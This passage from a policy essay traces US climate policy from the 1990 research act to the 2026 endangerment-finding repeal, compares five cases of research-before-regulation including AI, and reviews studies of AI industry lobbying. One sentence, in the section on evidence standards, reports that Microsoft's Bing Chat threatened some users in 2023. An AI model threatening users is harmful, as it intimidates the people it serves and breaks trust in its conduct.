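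The 1990 law kept NAPAP going to study the law's costs, benefits and effectiveness (NAPAP 2011). But it did not let the EPA tighten the cap when the health evidence arrived. The agency tried to do so through a separate rule in 2005, but in 2008 a federal court ruled that the rule's trading between states was unlawful. The replacement rule relied on limits for each state. The price of an allowance fell from more than $1,200 in 2005 to 56 cents by 2012.

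## Climate change: research programmes, voluntary targets and industry support for a carbon price

On 15 November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed the acid rain law, which required power stations to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. Burning coal, oil and gas also releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat and can affect the climate for centuries. The day after signing the acid rain law, Bush signed the Global Change Research Act, which created a lasting federal programme to study climate change but did not limit anyone's emissions.

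People often run together three things that companies have done about climate change:

- **Denying the science.** Exxon's own scientists had projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, yet in 2000 the company paid for a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science".
- **Asking for more research before any rule.** A company can do this honestly, and many people with nothing to sell have done the same.
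- **Endorsing a rule in general while opposing actual bills.** Several oil companies have supported a tax on carbon, for example, while they or their trade associations fought the climate laws that Congress was considering.

Requests for research and general endorsements matter most here, because both can take the place of a rule while sounding like cooperation.

### The 1990 act and the 1992 treaty

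In the *Global Change Research Act of 1990*, Congress found that effective policies would "rely on greatly improved scientific understanding". The act required the president to coordinate research across the government and to send Congress an assessment at least every four years. Each assessment had to cover the effects of global change on farming, energy, water and health, and the likely trends over the next 25 to 100 years. The act did not require any official to decide after an assessment whether to limit emissions, so it scores 1 on the five-step scale.

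Congress also stated that nothing in the research programme should "preclude or delay" federal action on climate change. It may have added this clause because it had just spent a decade hearing that it should wait for the acid rain programme to finish. The clause removed a legal excuse for waiting but did not require anyone to act.

The programme's funding grew from about $1 billion in 1990 to $4.2 billion in 2023, both in 2023 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). These totals need some caution because each agency decides which of its projects to count. Between 2020 and 2021, the National Science Foundation's share rose from $267 million to $709 million and the Interior Department's from $41 million to $222 million. These increases look more like a change in counting than a sudden increase in research. The programme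 had no power over any agency's budget.

Negotiations for a climate treaty began in 1991. European governments wanted targets and timetables for cutting carbon dioxide, like those in the Montreal Protocol for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (Hecht and Tirpak, 1995), the United States rejected them in any form, largely because of the projected cost. The main objection was thus economic, as it had been in the Reagan White House's acid rain papers, although officials also stressed gaps in the science.

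The treaty set rich countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing it. In *Statement on Signing the Framework Convention on Climate Change*, Bush (1992) praised the flexibility the treaty gave to national programmes. American emissions in 2000 were about 14 per cent above the 1990 level.

In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a stronger measure, a tax on the energy content of fuels. The House passed it but the Senate would not, and the climate plan Clinton published that October relied mostly on voluntary schemes. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That December, Clinton's negotiators agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below the 1990 level, but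 he never asked the Senate to approve it.

### From a mandatory limit to a voluntary target

In September 2000 George W. Bush, then running for president, promised a law requiring power stations to cut sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, mercury and carbon dioxide. In February 2002, as president, he proposed mandatory cuts in only the first three, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002) called the "three worst air pollutants". For greenhouse gases he offered a voluntary target, tax credits and more money for research and technology, so his position on carbon dioxide had softened from step 4 to step 2.

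Bush had announced the change in March 2001 in a letter to four Republican senators, citing electricity prices and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The same month he rejected the Kyoto Protocol, saying it would harm the economy (Oil & Gas Journal, *Bush proposes global warming, power plant emissions policy*, 2002).

The evidence of industry influence is better here than in most of the AI cases. On 1 March 2001 Haley Barbour, a lobbyist whose clients included electric utilities, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney to argue against regulating carbon dioxide. That June a State Department official met the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal, car and electricity companies. The official's talking points, which Greenpeace later obtained, included the line that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". When the coalition closed in early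 2002, it announced that it had "served its purpose" and strongly supported the technology-based policy Bush was about to publish.

The administration had plainly listened to the companies, and they liked the result. But an official flattering guests might exaggerate their influence, and Bush had other reasons. The senators had pressed him to drop the promise, California was short of electricity, and the Senate's unanimous vote in 1997 suggested that Kyoto had no chance of ratification.

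### How intensity can fall while emissions rise

The voluntary target was to lower the country's "greenhouse gas intensity" by 18 per cent in ten years. Intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas that an economy emits for each dollar of output. BuildingGreen's *Bush's Global Warming Initiative* gives the figures as 183 metric tons per million dollars in 2002 and 151 in 2012. Suppose that an economy of $10 trillion, roughly the size of America's in 2002, grows by 3 per cent a year and meets the target exactly:

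| | 2002 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ($ trillion) | 10.0 | 13.4 | +34% |
| Tons per $ million | 183 | 151 | –17% |
| Emissions (million tons) | 1,830 | 2,030 | +11% |

The country would meet its target while emitting 200 million tons more. Emissions would fall only if the economy grew by less than about 2 per cent a year. C2ES, a climate policy institute, calculated that the plan would let American emissions rise by 12 per cent, and the World Resources Institute, a research group, estimated 14 per cent. The Energy Department's forecasters expected intensity to fall by 14 per cent with no new policy, so the plan aimed to add about four percentage points to that decline.

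The administration argued that a cap would penalise growth, whereas an intensity target would allow growth that led to cleaner technology. In February 2003 the U.S. Department of Energy's *Meeting President Bush's Climate Change Challenge to Business and Industry* listed what the main industries had promised to do. Jonathan Lash, president of the World Resources Institute, called this voluntary programme "better than nothing under current political realities, but not much better", according to EHS Today's *Bush Announces Voluntary Initiatives to Address Climate Change*.

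The United States easily beat the target, and its emissions fell too. But a deep recession had cut growth and cheap natural gas had replaced a lot of coal, so the result is weak evidence that the voluntary promises worked. Emissions in 2012 were still about 5 per cent above the 1990 level, while Kyoto would have required them to be 7 per cent below it.

Unlike the 1990 act, the plan included a kind of decision date. Bush said that if progress was insufficient in 2012 and "sound science" justified it, the country would respond with further measures, possibly including a market-based programme. But he would have to leave office by January 2009, so the decision would fall to a successor who was not legally bound by his promise.

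### The coalition, the institute and the edited drafts

In *Advocating inaction*, the sociologist Brulle (2022) reconstructed the Global Climate Coalition's history from its papers. The coalition contested climate science, commissioned economic studies, ran public relations campaigns and lobbied politicians, all to prevent mandatory emissions cuts. In its mission statement, reproduced in DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, it held that the existing evidence did not support action "aimed solely at reducing or stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions". It also called further research on economic development "essential" for predicting how emissions would grow, according to Powerbase's *Global Climate Coalition*, a page on a campaigners' wiki.

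However, the coalition preferred economic arguments to scientific ones. Its public relations consultant, E. Bruce Harrison, wrote in the plan for 1994 and 1995 that economic consequences were likely to attract more attention than "statements about scientific uncertainties", according to The Intercept (2022). Members were to tell the press and politicians that voluntary programmes were already letting industry balance the economy and the environment. This resembles the tobacco companies' use of voluntary agreements, although some of the programmes probably did save energy.

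In 1995 the coalition's technical advisers drafted a primer that called the basic science of the greenhouse effect "well established". They also reviewed the main contrarian theories and found them unconvincing, but the coalition left that passage out of the version it distributed. The draft became public years later through a lawsuit. The episode is evidence about denial more than about research, but it makes it hard to believe that the coalition's appeals to uncertainty were sincere.

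The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, convened a team in 1998 that included employees of Exxon and Chevron. In its plan, the team defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. The largest budget item was $5 million over two years for a "Global Climate Science Data Center". The centre's main job would have been to supply journalists, legislators and others with arguments against the Kyoto Protocol, so the money belongs under public relations rather than research. The *New York Times* obtained the plan that April, before the team had raised the money, and it is unclear how much of the plan was carried out.

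Philip Cooney, a lawyer who had led the API's work on climate, became chief of staff of the White House's environmental council in 2001 and edited the government's climate research plans. He joined ExxonMobil in 2005, soon after the editing became public and he resigned. A House committee reported in 2007 that Cooney and colleagues had made at least 294 changes to the climate research programme's strategic plan, each emphasising uncertainty or playing down the human role in warming. Cooney told the committee that the changes reflected a National Academy of Sciences report and that his loyalty had been to the president.

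These marked-up drafts show that officials who favour research over regulation may also try to influence what the research seems to have found. They do not show industry turning a rule into a research programme, because Bush had already rejected the rule. The AI cases include no drafts of this kind.

### What the companies bought at universities

Oil companies also paid for research themselves. In November 2002, nine months after Bush's plan, Stanford University announced the Global Climate and Energy Project to study low-emission technologies such as hydrogen, solar power and underground storage of carbon dioxide. ExxonMobil promised up to $100 million over ten years, General Electric and Toyota $50 million each, and the oilfield company Schlumberger $25 million. Stanford owned the patents, the sponsors had exclusive commercial rights for the first five years, and their representatives sat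 on the committee that approved projects.

ExxonMobil's share was $10 million a year, less than a thousandth of its 2002 profit. The company featured the project in its advertising, so some of the money also bought publicity. The work still counts as risk research under the definition used here because it aimed to prevent harm from fossil fuels, even though it could also have produced something the sponsors could sell.

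BP made a larger deal in 2007, promising $500 million over ten years for biofuels research at the University of California, Berkeley, and two partner institutions. Up to $150 million of it was for BP's own confidential research, so as little as $350 million was for academic science.

Companies sometimes funded research that reached inconvenient conclusions. BP and the carmaker Ford paid for a climate programme at Princeton University. Its leaders, Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow, argued in a well-known 2004 paper that existing technologies could stop global emissions from growing for 50 years if governments expanded them enough. This weakened the case for waiting for better technology, which was central to Bush's plan.

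Funders' influence may be easier to detect across many reports than in a single one. In 2022 the economists Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp compared the language of reports from university energy centres. Centres that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while the others tended to favour renewables. The correlation does not prove that the funding changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may choose to fund centres that already favour gas.

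### Support for a carbon tax

A carbon tax charges a company for each ton of carbon dioxide its fuel will release. Most economists like it because it lets each company find the cheapest way to cut emissions. The law requires companies to pay the tax, so a request for one is closest to step 4.

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, when the idea had little support in Congress. Democrats were instead preparing a cap on emissions with tradable permits, modelled partly on the acid rain programme. The House passed their bill that June by 219 votes to 212. ExxonMobil opposed the bill and spent about $27 million that year on federal lobbying, which covered many subjects besides climate.

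BP, Shell and ConocoPhillips had joined environmental groups in a partnership that asked for a mandatory cap on emissions. All three also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute (API), which organised rallies against the House bill in the summer of 2009, so their dues helped to pay for a campaign against a kind of law they had publicly requested. BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership in February 2010, and the Senate's leaders gave up on the bill that July.

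In 2017 ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total backed the Climate Leadership Council's plan for a carbon tax starting at $40 a ton, which would add about 36 cents a gallon to the price of petrol. The plan would return the money to households in equal payments and end much of the federal regulation of carbon dioxide. It originally also protected companies from lawsuits over past emissions, but the council dropped that part in 2019. The companies were therefore asking for one binding rule in place of several others, much as AI companies have asked for a single federal law in place of state ones. The exchange could be good for the public if the tax were high enough.

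The companies gave the plan modest financial support. In 2018 ExxonMobil promised $1 million over two years to a group campaigning for it, while spending about $11 million a year on federal lobbying of all kinds. The same year BP gave around $13 million to a successful campaign against a ballot measure in Washington state that would have introduced a carbon fee starting at $15 a ton. BP argued that the measure was badly designed because it exempted some large polluters. This objection was at least partly sincere, since BP supported the cap on emissions that the state's legislature passed in 2021.

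#### The recording of 2021

In May 2021, journalists from Unearthed, which Greenpeace UK runs, posed as recruitment consultants and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. Channel 4 News broadcast the recording on 30 June. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, that the company "kind of" knew that, and that supporting a carbon tax "gives us a talking point". He also said that ExxonMobil had fought some of the science and had joined "shadow groups" to work against early efforts on climate.

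ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that McCoy's comments "in no way represent the company's position" on climate policy and that the company remained committed to carbon pricing. McCoy apologised. The Climate Leadership Council suspended ExxonMobil's membership that August.

McCoy was speaking in private, but he thought he was talking to people who might find him a job, which gave him a reason to sound shrewd and well connected. His political forecast was still accurate. The House had passed a resolution condemning carbon taxes in 2018, and no federal carbon tax has come close to passing since. The company's small spending on the campaign also fits what he said.

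ExxonMobil could nonetheless have sincerely wanted a carbon tax, even if it expected the proposal to fail and enjoyed the credit for supporting it. The company had become a large producer of natural gas, which would gain from the tax at the expense of coal. A uniform tax would also be easier to plan for than a series of regulations.

#### The 2024 staff report

In April 2024, after a multi-year investigation, Democrats on two congressional committees published a 66-page report on BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell, the API and the US Chamber of Commerce (House Oversight Committee Democrats' *New Joint Bicameral Staff Report Reveals Big Oil’s Campaign of Climate Denial* (2024)). Their staff argued that the industry had moved from denying climate change to "deception, disinformation and doublespeak" (Axios' *Democrats unveil Big Oil report after 3-year investigation* (2024)). They also concluded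 that companies had used partnerships with universities to make themselves more credible.

The new documents went back only to November 2015, so they are mainly evidence about endorsement without action. According to *Congressional report reveals how big oil engaged in disinformation* (Li, 2024), the report accuses companies of lobbying against climate regulations that they publicly supported. NRDC's *Unveiling Big Oil's Campaign of Lies* quotes an internal BP document: "No one is committed to anything other than to stay in the game". NRDC is a campaign group, and a single line from a large company's files may be one employee's view.

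Only Democrats issued the report, and their staff chose what to quote. ExxonMobil responded that the allegations were old and that it had already answered them. Even so, the documents came from the companies, and the charge about lobbying matches the public record from 2009.

### The research became the basis for a rule

Sceptics had long argued that satellites showed much less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers showed on the ground. Bush had offered research instead of limits on emissions, and in 2006 the first report from his reorganised research programme traced most of the global discrepancy to errors in the satellite and weather balloon data. This finding removed one of the best scientific arguments for waiting to impose limits.

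That research then had legal consequences. Several states and environmental groups had asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act of 1970. The agency refused in 2003, giving as reasons scientific uncertainty and a conflict with the president's voluntary approach. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the act, and that the EPA could not refuse for policy reasons of that kind but had to decide whether the science showed a danger.

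In December 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare. It relied mainly on published assessments, including those of the federal research programme. Limits on new vehicles (step 4) followed in 2010. The research contributed to a binding rule, but only because an older law, unlike the 1990 research act, required the EPA to act once it found a danger.

Congress never put a price on carbon dioxide, though California and a group of north-eastern states did. Senate Democrats discussed a carbon tax in 2021 but dropped it. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered an estimated $369 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits. A tax of $40 a ton would have cost a plant emitting a million tons a year $40 million annually. The act instead offered up to $85 for each ton a plant captured and stored underground, so the same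 plant could receive up to $85 million a year. The act did charge oil and gas companies for excess emissions of methane, which warms the planet much faster than carbon dioxide.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration attacked the research, the subsidies and the rules at about the same time.

In April 2025 the administration cancelled the contract for the research programme's coordinating office, which depended heavily on it. In 2022 the office had 25 contract staff and three employees on loan from agencies. The administration also dismissed the people writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, the four-yearly report that the 1990 act requires. By July the programme's website was offline. The White House had named NASA as the new host for the earlier assessments, but NASA said it had "no legal obligations" to publish them, according to *NASA won't publish key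 climate change report online*.

The administration later revived the programme under different leadership. *The administration has a new climate change office* (Waldman, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who often criticises climate science, was running the programme and had been asking on social media what the next assessment should include. *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, a draft by the Climate Working Group (CWG), suggests one possible direction. The group, five critics of mainstream climate science appointed by the energy secretary, argued that the 2023 assessment violated the 1990 act and that the government must replace it.

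On 25 August 2026 the programme proposed amending the 2023 assessment so that federal agencies would not treat its worst-case projections as "expected" or even "policy-relevant" (Frazin 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*). The proposal had some scientific basis, since UN scientists had said earlier in the year that a worst-case scenario was no longer plausible. But Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*) pointed out that it put no similar caveat on the most optimistic scenario. California's attorney general objected that the proposal did not say who wrote or reviewed it (*Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists*).

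Other research lost federal support too. In January 2026 Trump withdrew the United States from the 1992 climate treaty and the UN's scientific panel on climate (National Security Archive, 2026). In August the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told contributors to its annual Arctic report that it would stop supporting it, according to E&E News' *NOAA to end support for Arctic climate change report*.

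In July 2025, Congress passed a law that ended the tax credits for electric cars, phased out those for wind and solar power early, and postponed the methane charge until 2034. The law kept the tax credit for carbon storage, which oil companies wanted, and increased it for companies that use the captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) based the decision on what the agency called the "best reading" of the Clean Air Act, which was that Congress had never given it power to regulate vehicle emissions to protect the global climate. This was mainly a legal argument, so better climate research could not have answered it. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* explained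 that limits on power stations and other fixed sources initially remained, but the EPA later repealed part of the power station limits. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the harm from the extra air pollution at about $780 billion, on top of the lost climate benefits.

*GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that challenges to both repeals by states and campaign groups were still pending on 19 November. The Supreme Court is also considering whether federal law stops Colorado communities from suing oil companies over climate damage. The companies argue that it does, but the EPA has made that harder to argue by denying that it has authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles. This may help explain why the API supported the repeal for vehicles but said in January that it would not support one for fixed sources.

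### Whether the research was easier to cut

| | Who created it | How it ended | Time after Trump took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the sixth assessment | Federal agencies, under the 1990 act | Officials cancelled a contract and dismissed the authors | 3 months |
| Tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars | Congress | Congress passed a new law | 5 months |
| Greenhouse gas standards for vehicles | The EPA, under the Clean Air Act | The EPA proposed a repeal, took comments and issued a final rule | 13 months |

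The assessment was the easiest to stop because officials didn't have to publish a proposal, answer objections or win a vote, and no company had a legal duty that depended on it. The vehicle standards took four times as long to remove, and their defenders can still ask a court to restore them. This comparison covers only one administration, though. The EPA was still able to remove the standards because it had made the finding behind them and could withdraw it. The acid rain cap is safer because Congress wrote the numbers into the law.

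Research as a whole fared better than the office that summarised it. Trump asked Congress to cut NASA's science budget for 2026 by nearly half, to $3.9 billion, but Congress provided about $7.25 billion. NASA's satellite programmes and laboratories employ people in many states, which gives members of Congress from those states reason to defend them. The coordinating office, which cost $8.1 million in 2020, had no such constituency.

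The 1990 act still gives the assessment some protection. The second one was due in 2004, and when the George W. Bush administration missed the deadline, campaigners sued. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*, a federal judge ordered the government in 2007 to produce it by the following May, and it did. The sixth is due in 2027, so campaigners may soon have a similar case. But the act lets the government choose the authors, and Wielicki's office could meet the deadline with an assessment that most climate scientists would reject. Some of the dismissed scientists have started publishing the kind of research the assessment would have used, according to SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026), though officials don't have to consider it.

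## How the cases compare: who preferred research, why it won, and when rules followed

AI is the only one of the five cases in which industry made the strongest call for regulation. In the others, the strongest proposals came from a senator, a former official, foreign governments or campaigners, and most companies resisted them or stayed out of the argument. The table omits bans and moratoriums, which fall outside the five-step scale, and counts only US federal rules.

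| | AI | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | Acid rain | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest ask (step) | Licences from a new agency (5) | Licences from a national commission (5) | Approval before sale (5) | Binding emission cuts (4) | Binding emission targets (4) |
| Who made it | OpenAI and Microsoft | Senator Kennedy | J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official | Canada, north-eastern states, environmental groups | European governments |
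| What government granted first | Research budgets and voluntary tests | Guidelines that bound only grant holders | A research act, then voluntary reporting | A ten-year research programme | A research programme, then voluntary targets |
| Main opponents of the stronger version | Many Republicans, IBM, later OpenAI itself | Academic biologists and universities | No large campaign, but little support in Congress | Utilities, eastern coal producers, the Reagan administration | Oil, coal, car and electricity companies, and the Senate |
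| Risk research as a share of funding | No full count | No reliable figure | 1.0 to 3.6% in 2005–06 | Nearly all of the programme | Nearly all of the programme |
| Years from first call for limits to first binding rule | 9 (2014–2023) | 12 (1974–1986) | 15 (2002–2017) | At least 10 (1980–1990) | At least 19 (1991–2010) |
| What triggered the rule | Rapid progress after ChatGPT | Products nearing the market and a lawsuit over a field test | The failure of voluntary reporting | A new president, a new Senate leader and emissions trading | A Supreme Court ruling |

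How long rules took to follow depends heavily on what counts as a rule. The NIH's grant conditions took effect two years after the biologists' 1974 letter, and Cambridge passed its own law within three years of it. The EPA was issuing orders on individual nanomaterials long before its general reporting rule of 2017. Biden's reporting order for AI developers lasted less than 15 months.

The funding shares are even harder to compare. AI and nanotechnology budgets mostly pay for developing a technology, so the share spent on its risks is informative, whereas the acid rain and climate programmes existed to study a hazard. The closest proxy for federal spending on AI risk research is the AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of up to $10 million. That was about a third of 1 per cent of the government's non-defence spending on AI research, though other agencies also paid for some risk research.

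The government did not finish a planned research programme and then write the first rule because of the findings in any of the five cases. The climate assessments came closest, but the EPA relied on them only after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not refuse to consider the question.

### Why research won

People who disagree about rules can often agree on research. DuPont and Environmental Defense jointly asked for more research on nanotechnology's risks while staying vague about new rules, and the founders of rival AI laboratories signed the same research letter in 2015. Acid rain also fits this pattern, because a study committed neither the Midwest nor the north-east to paying for emissions cuts. Recombinant DNA doesn't fit it well, because supporters of a law disagreed about preemption, which left only the NIH guidelines.

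A research programme needs an appropriation but no new legal powers. This explanation for why research won fits more of the record than any other. None of the research acts on acid rain, climate and nanotechnology gave an agency new authority over companies. When binding rules came, officials usually relied on older laws for their authority, as with Biden's order, the biotechnology framework, the nanomaterials rule and the vehicle limits. Only the acid rain limits required Congress to create a new power. So a hazard covered by an existing law is much more likely to get a binding rule, and existing laws mostly don't cover frontier AI.

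Researchers benefit from research budgets, but this only partly explains the positions they took. In 1983 two panels of scientists strengthened the case for cutting sulphur emissions instead of asking for another decade of grants. The biologists who fought Kennedy's commission mainly wanted to keep control of their own laboratories. Maynard did ask for more research money, though partly to shift funding towards health and environmental agencies.

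The evidence that companies preferred research because it spared them a duty is strongest for climate, where an American official's talking points credited an industry coalition with helping to defeat the Kyoto Protocol. The White House papers on acid rain also support this explanation, although officials wrote them. OpenAI's conduct in 2024 fits too, since it opposed California's SB 1047 while backing federal bills on research and testing. The explanation fails for recombinant DNA, because the commercial industry was too small to matter much in 1977. It fits AI less well in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic asked for compulsory tests.

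The remaining possibility is that people asked for research because they knew too little. One test is what they did when evidence arrived. Biologists relaxed their controls as reassuring results accumulated, though sometimes before those results were published. The Reagan administration kept asking for research after the 1983 reviews, and the Global Climate Coalition kept citing uncertainty after its own advisers had called the basic science well established. Ignorance therefore explains the early years of a delay much better than the later ones. It also doesn't explain the lack of disclosure rules well, because makers of nanomaterials already knew what they were making.

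### Studies of industry influence on AI policy

The most direct evidence about how AI companies influence American policy comes from interviews with people who watch them do it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews from January and February of that year. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and a few Europeans. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

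| Channel | What it means | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers through money, jobs or computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
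| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that industry pressure would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. These views are the opposite of what Stigler's theory would predict, and they fit Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture quite well.

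The sample was small and not random, and the table of channels may have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel as important, not how often it changed a law. Wei and colleagues set out to study harmful influence, so they left out cases in which a company's advice improved a policy. They finished the interviews around the time Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, before the companies had a strict American bill to fight.

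Their findings on universities are the most relevant to research funding. Interviewees described academics who depended on companies for grants and for the computing power that large models require. One recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI ethics conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. An affiliation doesn't prove that anyone changed a conclusion. But if companies gain influence by paying for research, public money for independent risk research should weaken that influence, which is why the authors recommend independent funding. A government that funds research instead of making a rule may therefore help companies in the short term while also making it harder for them to mislead it later.

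In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws. Twenty-five articles came from a collection shared among researchers, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three AI summits. The team recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common accompanying argument, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

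These numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' collection but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The two people labelling each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35, before they discussed their differences. Many of the instances were alleged breaches of copyright or privacy law, which may be serious but are not capture in Carpenter's sense unless they change what the government does. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, and their list is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

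In their study of public comments, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and others in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as an earlier study of public health comments had found. Thirty-eight organisations, a third of them civil society groups, accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Of businesses' citations to their own research, 64 per cent were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues think the thin evidence in business comments fits poorly with the industry's own appeals for evidence-based policy.

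### How much evidence a rule should need

AI researchers disagree about those appeals. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the existing evidence is biased, because companies control much of it and researchers study what is easy to measure. Their example was Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published an account of what went wrong. They also warned that a good record can mislead, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

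They also argued that the 2024 article's goals for researchers and policymakers, such as a classification of AI risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. They added that five of its authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the article did not list. A note later added to the article acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them.

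Casper and colleagues also invited readers to guess the sources of three similar quotations, two from opponents of action on tobacco and climate and one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. The close resemblance shows only that people can misuse the argument. Biologists said much the same about Kennedy's bill in 1977, and later evidence supported their view of the hazard.

Yet the two sides agree on a good deal. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 measures that would produce evidence. Most would require developers to register models, assess risks, report incidents or keep documents that regulators can inspect. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI. Later that year, Bommasani and colleagues accepted that companies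 had used demands for evidence to justify inaction on tobacco. They called on governments to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harm after a model's release, and to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith.

California passed a law based on this common ground. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The report favours policies that generate evidence through transparency, outside audits and reports of harmful events, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, praised the draft for its "evidence-seeking policy" and cited Casper's paper. SB 53 followed within months. A call for evidence thus led to a binding rule at step 3, which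 rarely happened in the earlier cases.

The two groups still disagree about stricter rules. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine. Casper's group replies that any forecast of marginal risk will be partly speculative. They also disagree about rules that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of computing. Bommasani's group warns against relying on cost or computing alone, while Casper's group thinks the worst result of a badly set registration threshold is some unnecessary paperwork.

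The older cases don't show which standard of evidence is right. A high standard would have spared biologists a licensing commission they probably didn't need, but it would also have delayed the acid rain law, whose main benefit, better human health, became clear only after it passed. But Casper's group probably underestimates the burden of disclosure, as the poor entries in France's register of nanomaterials suggest.

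### Cases chosen because rules came late

The four historical cases can't show that research causes delay, because they were chosen partly for their delays. Suppose governments faced 40 new hazards, funded research first for 20 of them, and regulated half of each group within ten years. Research would then have made no difference. But a historian who collected only the hazards with research and a late rule would find ten examples, all of which would seem to show that research causes delay.

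Causation could also run the other way. A government that has already decided not to regulate may fund research to have something to announce, as Reagan did with acid rain in 1984. The research then doesn't cause the delay. A proper test would need a list of hazards chosen without regard to how they turned out, and nobody seems to have compiled one. The next best test is a case in which industry asked for research and strong rules followed anyway.

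### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research, and that DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for answers. DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

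The request did not delay regulation for long. Consumers began to avoid CFC sprays, the manufacturer Johnson Wax stopped making them in 1975, and Oregon banned them. In 1978 the federal government banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols, four years after the theory appeared and seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer.

The EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its controls, but the proposal stalled. The National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, which weakened the case for a rule. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped paying for its research into substitutes. The case for a rule revived in May 1985, when British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

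In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support a worldwide limit. It had previously cited scientific uncertainty as a reason for regulators to wait. But it had concluded that the main questions could take decades to answer and that "it now would be prudent to limit world-wide emissions" in the meantime, although it still saw no immediate danger at current levels.

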